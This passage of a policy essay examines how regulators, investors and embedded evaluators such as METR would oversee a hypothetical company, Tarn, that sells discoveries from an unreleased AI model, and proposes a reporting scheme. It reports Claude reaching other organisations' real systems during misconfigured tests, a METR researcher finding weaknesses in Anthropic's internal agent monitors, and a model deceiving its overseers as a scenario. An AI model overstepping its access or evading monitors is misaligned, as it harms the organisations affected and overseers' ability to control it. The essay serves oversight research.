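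Investors might learn of a stolen model before the state safety offices did. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US attorney general allows a delay on security grounds. Tarn's main asset is its model, so the theft of that model would almost certainly count as material, even if nobody had been hurt.

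Tarn could avoid nearly all of this by staying private, as Isomorphic's funding shows a company can do even when it needs billions.

### Who would learn what, and when

The table assumes that Tarn is listed in the United States, keeps its New York office and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It starts in January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. The EU column applies only if the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cover Tarn.

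| Event at Tarn | State regulators | EU AI Office | Investors and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn starts to train its first frontier model | New York learns that Tarn is a developer when it registers | Within two weeks of Tarn learning that the model will pass the threshold | Tarn's name on New York's list and its published framework |
| Staff start using a new model | In the next internal-use summary, if Tarn has assessed the risk and mentions the model | In a model report | A summary of the training data, if the EU duties apply |
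| The model deceives its overseers and raises the risk of a catastrophe | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Without undue delay, if it counts as a serious incident | Anonymised yearly reports, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York |
| Thieves copy the model but hurt nobody | No specific duty to tell them | Without undue delay, if it counts as a serious breach | Four business days after Tarn decides that the theft is material |
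| Tarn sells a flaw to a government in secret | No specific duty to tell them | No specific duty to tell it | At most, that one unnamed customer supplies 10 per cent or more of revenue |
| The model fails at 99 tasks in 100 | Only if Tarn puts it in a summary | Possibly, in test results or documents that the office requests | Only if investors would consider it important and Tarn has a duty to disclose it |

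## Outside inspectors and proposed reports

State regulators would learn the failure rate of Tarn's model only if Tarn chose to tell them. An inspector working inside the company could look it up. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let inspectors in, and several people proposed rules that would give outsiders more information about unreleased models. Parts of these arrangements would suit a company that sells only discoveries, though none were designed for one.

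### The first inspectors inside AI companies

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company, close to what an employee has. The consulting firm Accenture was the first to sign up. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started too.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

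OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study what goes on inside AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR had accepted much tighter terms for a review that it published on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report of August. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

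| | METR's October review | METR's team inside Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | One internal report | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessors can | Whatever falls within the agreed scope |
| Can the company stop publication? | Yes | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| What can the company remove? | Anything | Certain categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information |

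In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

### The dispute over what inspectors may publish

Two days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. But in public, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

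The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rival companies. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so it would need a separate team for each under such a rule.

Anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over evaluators' reports as of 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while new ones need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports and said evaluators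 could disclose when it had made large cuts to a report.

Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that a company's most valuable secrets can also be evidence about risk. A chart of how fast its internal models are improving, for example, would help a rival plan and help the public judge whether AI research is speeding up. The overlap would be even greater at a company that sold discoveries. Its success rate, its cost per discovery and the problems it is working on would be trade secrets, and also what outsiders would most need to know.

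### What the inspectors found

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

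The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Any customer could read the public version, but nobody could have guessed from it that the missing examples suggested weaker monitoring.

In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That lack of reports is informative only because so many people use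 Opus 4.6, so an inspector at a company that sold only discoveries would not have this kind of evidence.

Preparing for an inspection can reveal problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had accessed other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been set up wrongly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

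Inspectors can also test a company's defences, which customers can't see, by attacking them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several new weaknesses.

### What the inspections depend on

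Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

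METR's later reviews are evidence against the charge of partiality, because an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call Anthropic's report far from adequate. The complaint about staff is harder to dismiss, because METR's autumn team did about as much work as one person does in half a year, at a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR on. Anthropic has other reasons to continue. It has made public promises, including a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and its customers and shareholders might notice if it broke them. A private company that sold discoveries to thirty buyers would face much less of this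 pressure.

Funding is another weakness. METR took no payment for its autumn work, although Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Accenture's arrangement looks more like the one that produced lenient audits in Gujarat. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including how to fund them.

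Even a well-funded and independent inspector would have trouble measuring what a model can do. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent for easy comparison. She also said that good software around a weaker model could make it outperform a stronger one. An inspector at a company like Tarn would therefore have to test the model together with the tools its staff use.

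### A list of facts to report

Inspectors can examine a company in depth, but only now and then. Charnock and colleagues propose regular reports on the models that AI companies use internally, under four headings:

| Heading | Examples of what a company would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from the company's public ones, and its share of the computing used to run models internally |
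| Usage | Which tasks it does, and for how long it works without a person steering it |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors it, and whether staff have tried to fool the monitoring |
| Governance | Who may use it, and which uses the company forbids |

If a company couldn't report everything, it would start with four things: which worrying behaviours it looks for and how it would respond to them, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it has, and how many of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. Regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details, and the public would get a summary.

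The summary is meant to address companies' worries about rivals. For instance, if competitors learned that a company had moved much of its computing to internal research, they might do the same, so the company could give that figure only to regulators.

A more serious objection is that outsiders couldn't check the reports. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators could later use the written record as evidence against them. This seems too optimistic. Gujarat's auditors also left a written record, but nobody could use it against them until someone took a second set of measurements. Charnock and colleagues have a better answer in METR's inspections, which could provide a second set of measurements to check the companies' reports against.

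Their proposal would also miss much of what a seller of discoveries does. It covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, but looking for drugs isn't on the list. Charnock and colleagues expect unreleased models to do privileged tasks as well, which is probably true of a general model like Tarn's. But Tarn could then describe its AI research at length and cover its drug searches in a single line. They also considered asking how many internal deployments a company has, but decided that other questions mattered more. For a company with no public models, this may be the most important question, because a regulator could use the answer to check whether any reports were missing.

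### Waiting, and releasing the model first

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that go beyond reporting. They would require outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. They would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find faults before the model could pass them on to its successor.

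At the recent pace of Anthropic's scores, models improve by about five to seven points in 60 to 90 days, so a company that waited that long could fall behind one that didn't. A law would bind all American companies equally, but not their Chinese competitors, which are only a few months behind. A much longer wait would be hard to sustain without an international agreement.

Outsiders would learn little from the wait alone about a company that sells discoveries. Tarn could spend those 90 days using its new model to look for drugs and software flaws. The rule might even encourage other companies to sell discoveries, because each would have a very capable model that it couldn't yet use for AI research.

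Patel supports the waiting period but would require the company to keep the model publicly available throughout. A company could still keep a model to itself if it didn't use it to build another. The public version could have safeguards and refuse to do advanced AI research, so Anthropic could have used Mythos in-house once Fable had been on sale for 90 days.

Critics reply that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public shouldn't trust them with the much more dangerous job of building the next model. This is convincing if the danger comes from the model itself, but less so if it comes from users. If one person in a million wanted to build a weapon, a model with a billion users would have about 1,000 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would probably have none. A model could therefore be fairly safe among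 vetted staff and still be unsafe to release.

Filters on the public version reduce the danger but also limit what testers can learn. A company could meet Patel's requirement by releasing a version so restricted that it revealed little about the one its staff used. The rule would need to limit how much the two versions could differ, and someone inside the company would have to check compliance.

Public release also lets rivals copy the model by distillation and ends the profits from exclusive use. In the earlier example, exclusive use earned an extra $800 million a month and selling access earned $500 million. Three months of public release would cost the company $2.4 billion and bring in $1.5 billion, a net loss of $0.9 billion before any losses from copying. A company would probably accept that loss if it needed the model to build a better one, but if it was content with its current model,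 it could keep that model secret and go on selling discoveries.

Brinton, who calculated the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, would allow companies to use only public models for AI research. An inspector could check this fairly easily by asking whether each model used for the research was on sale to the public. But researchers constantly experiment on unfinished models, including to make them safer, so the rule would have to distinguish between studying a new model and using it to do research. Like Patel's proposal, this one would not cover a model used only to look for new drugs.

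### Opening the research to everyone

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, would ideally like outsiders to see nearly everything. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made as part of a deal between the United States and China. Everyone could see anything that an AI company's researchers could see, such as training code, and run any experiment that those researchers could run. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and customers' data would stay secret.

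Cotra had seen the drawbacks of narrower access while working on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which four companies gave METR access to their internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR could only ask the companies questions with an obvious link to risk, so it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the material, and when they were able to talk to others, they heard many points they hadn't considered.

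METR's November assessment had a similar problem. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Redaction therefore kept outsiders from both checking the evidence and helping to interpret it.

Full transparency would restore most of what outsiders lose when a company stops selling access. They could run the company's models on problems they chose and count the failures. But anyone could also repeat the company's searches, which would leave it with few discoveries to sell. Cotra calls the idea "a very tall order", because it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. Under the proposed deal, China would have to open its research too, which partly answers the second objection. Cotra expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement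 based on outside auditors, and warns that this will make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

### A report for sellers of discoveries

Short of full transparency, none of these proposals would show how often a seller's model succeeds or how many of its discoveries the seller keeps to itself. A report could show both by combining parts of the proposals with rules from other fields. The combination in this table is new, as are the parts marked "new".

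| Part of the report | What the company would do | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register each model under a code name within two weeks of its first real work | Clinical trial registries and the EU's two-week notice; starting from first real work is new |
| Trigger | Report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Charnock and colleagues |
| Model used | Say how it relates to public models and give its scores on a few standard tests | Charnock and colleagues |
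| Attempts and computing power | Count the tasks started, the results tested and the successes, and give the chip-hours used | Reporting computing power comes from Charnock and colleagues; counting attempts is new |
| Human share | Say what people chose, steered or corrected | Charnock and colleagues on autonomy, and Hexagon's labels for papers |
| Class of buyer | Give the type of buyer but no names | New |
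| Results withheld | Give the number and the reasons, with a hash of each result | The hashes come from Anthropic's ledger of software flaws; the count is new |
| Recipient | Send the full report to a regulator and publish a summary | Charnock and colleagues |
| Permitted delay | Publish facts about the model within another 90 days, and facts about a discovery after a fix or patent publication | Patent and software-flaw rules; separating the two kinds of fact is new |
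| Spot checks | Admit evaluators whom the regulator chooses and pays from a levy | Duflo and colleagues, and METR's inspections |
| Sanction | Appear on a public list if late, pay a fine based on revenue, and stop using the model to build its successor until the report is in | The Bennett Institute's website, the EU's AI Act and Amodei's waiting period; using the wait as a penalty is new |

The separate delays matter because a company usually has a much better reason to hide a discovery than to hide facts about the model that made it. Tarn would help attackers by revealing an unfixed flaw, but not by revealing that an unreleased model had found it on its 500th attempt. The regulator doesn't need the flaw itself, and shouldn't hold a collection of unfixed flaws that would attract thieves. A hash would be enough for Tarn to prove later what it had found.

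A report that counts attempts must define an attempt. In Anthropic's August work on the zeta function, a single request led to 650 failed ideas. The simplest rule would be to count each assigned task once, however many ideas the model tries. A company could still improve its apparent success rate by merging small tasks into large ones, but this wouldn't change the number of chip-hours, so the report should include both the task count and the chip-hours.

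Spot checks also have to find work that the company left out, and evaluators can't do this by checking the entries in a report. They could instead pick random hours of chip time from the company's computing records and ask which reported task each hour belonged to. If a share *m* of the hours went to unreported work, the chance of finding at least one such hour in *k* checks would be

1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

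If 5 per cent of the hours were unreported, 60 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unreported hour. This assumes the records are complete. A cloud provider's bills could confirm the total, but a company with its own data centres would be harder to check. Evaluators would also repeat some of the tasks on a copy of the model, which the company would have to keep.

The last sanction would work even on a company that never deploys its model, because nearly every AI company wants to build a better model and would lose ground to competitors each week that a late report delayed that work.

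Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up its procedures. After that, much of the information could come from records that the company's computers keep automatically. The human share of the work might be the most awkward part to report, since a rival that obtained it could use it to challenge a patent. Sales to the federal government are a bigger gap, because a secrecy clause in the contract might override a state's reporting rule. Only Congress could therefore make this part of the report reliable.

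### The report filled in

Suppose Tarn's staff begin using a new model, Heron, for paid work on 3 March 2027. They ask it for compounds that block an enzyme involved in kidney disease, and Tarn licenses the best one to a drugmaker in May.

| | Full report to the regulator, 1 June | Public summary, 30 August |
|---|---|---|
| Model used | Heron, registered on 10 March | Heron, registered on 10 March |
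| Relation to public models | No public version; full scores on five standard tests | No public version; ahead of public models in chemistry and level with them in programming |
| Task | Block a named enzyme | Drug design |
| Attempts | 12,000 designs, of which a laboratory tested 300 and 9 worked | The same figures |
| Computing power | 60,000 chip-hours, costing $180,000 | About $200,000 |
| Human share | Chemists chose the enzyme and the 300 designs to test; Heron designed the molecules | The same, without naming the enzyme |
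| Class of buyer | Drugmaker | Drugmaker |
| Results withheld | 8, of which Tarn kept 6 in reserve and 2 because they were highly poisonous; a hash of each | 8, including 2 for safety reasons |

Without the report, outsiders would see one licensed compound and perhaps a press release. The report would let them work out that Heron's success rate was at least 0.075 per cent, the rate if all 11,700 untested designs would have failed. The rate was probably below the 3 per cent found among the tested designs, because the chemists would have picked the most promising ones to test. Each success cost about $20,000 in computing, so a thief wouldn't need to be rich to use the model.

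The regulator would also learn that Heron can design poisons. Present state law would require Tarn to mention this in its internal-use summary only if it had assessed the risk. The proposed report would count the two withheld compounds whether or not anyone at Tarn had thought about weapons. The regulator could then send an evaluator to find out how easily Heron would produce more.

The regulator can't judge Heron's other abilities from the kidney search. Tarn might never ask Heron to attack a computer network or deceive its overseers, so a count of attempts wouldn't measure its ability to do either. The regulator would have to rely on the standard tests, and an evaluator should rerun them because Tarn chose how hard to try when it first ran them.
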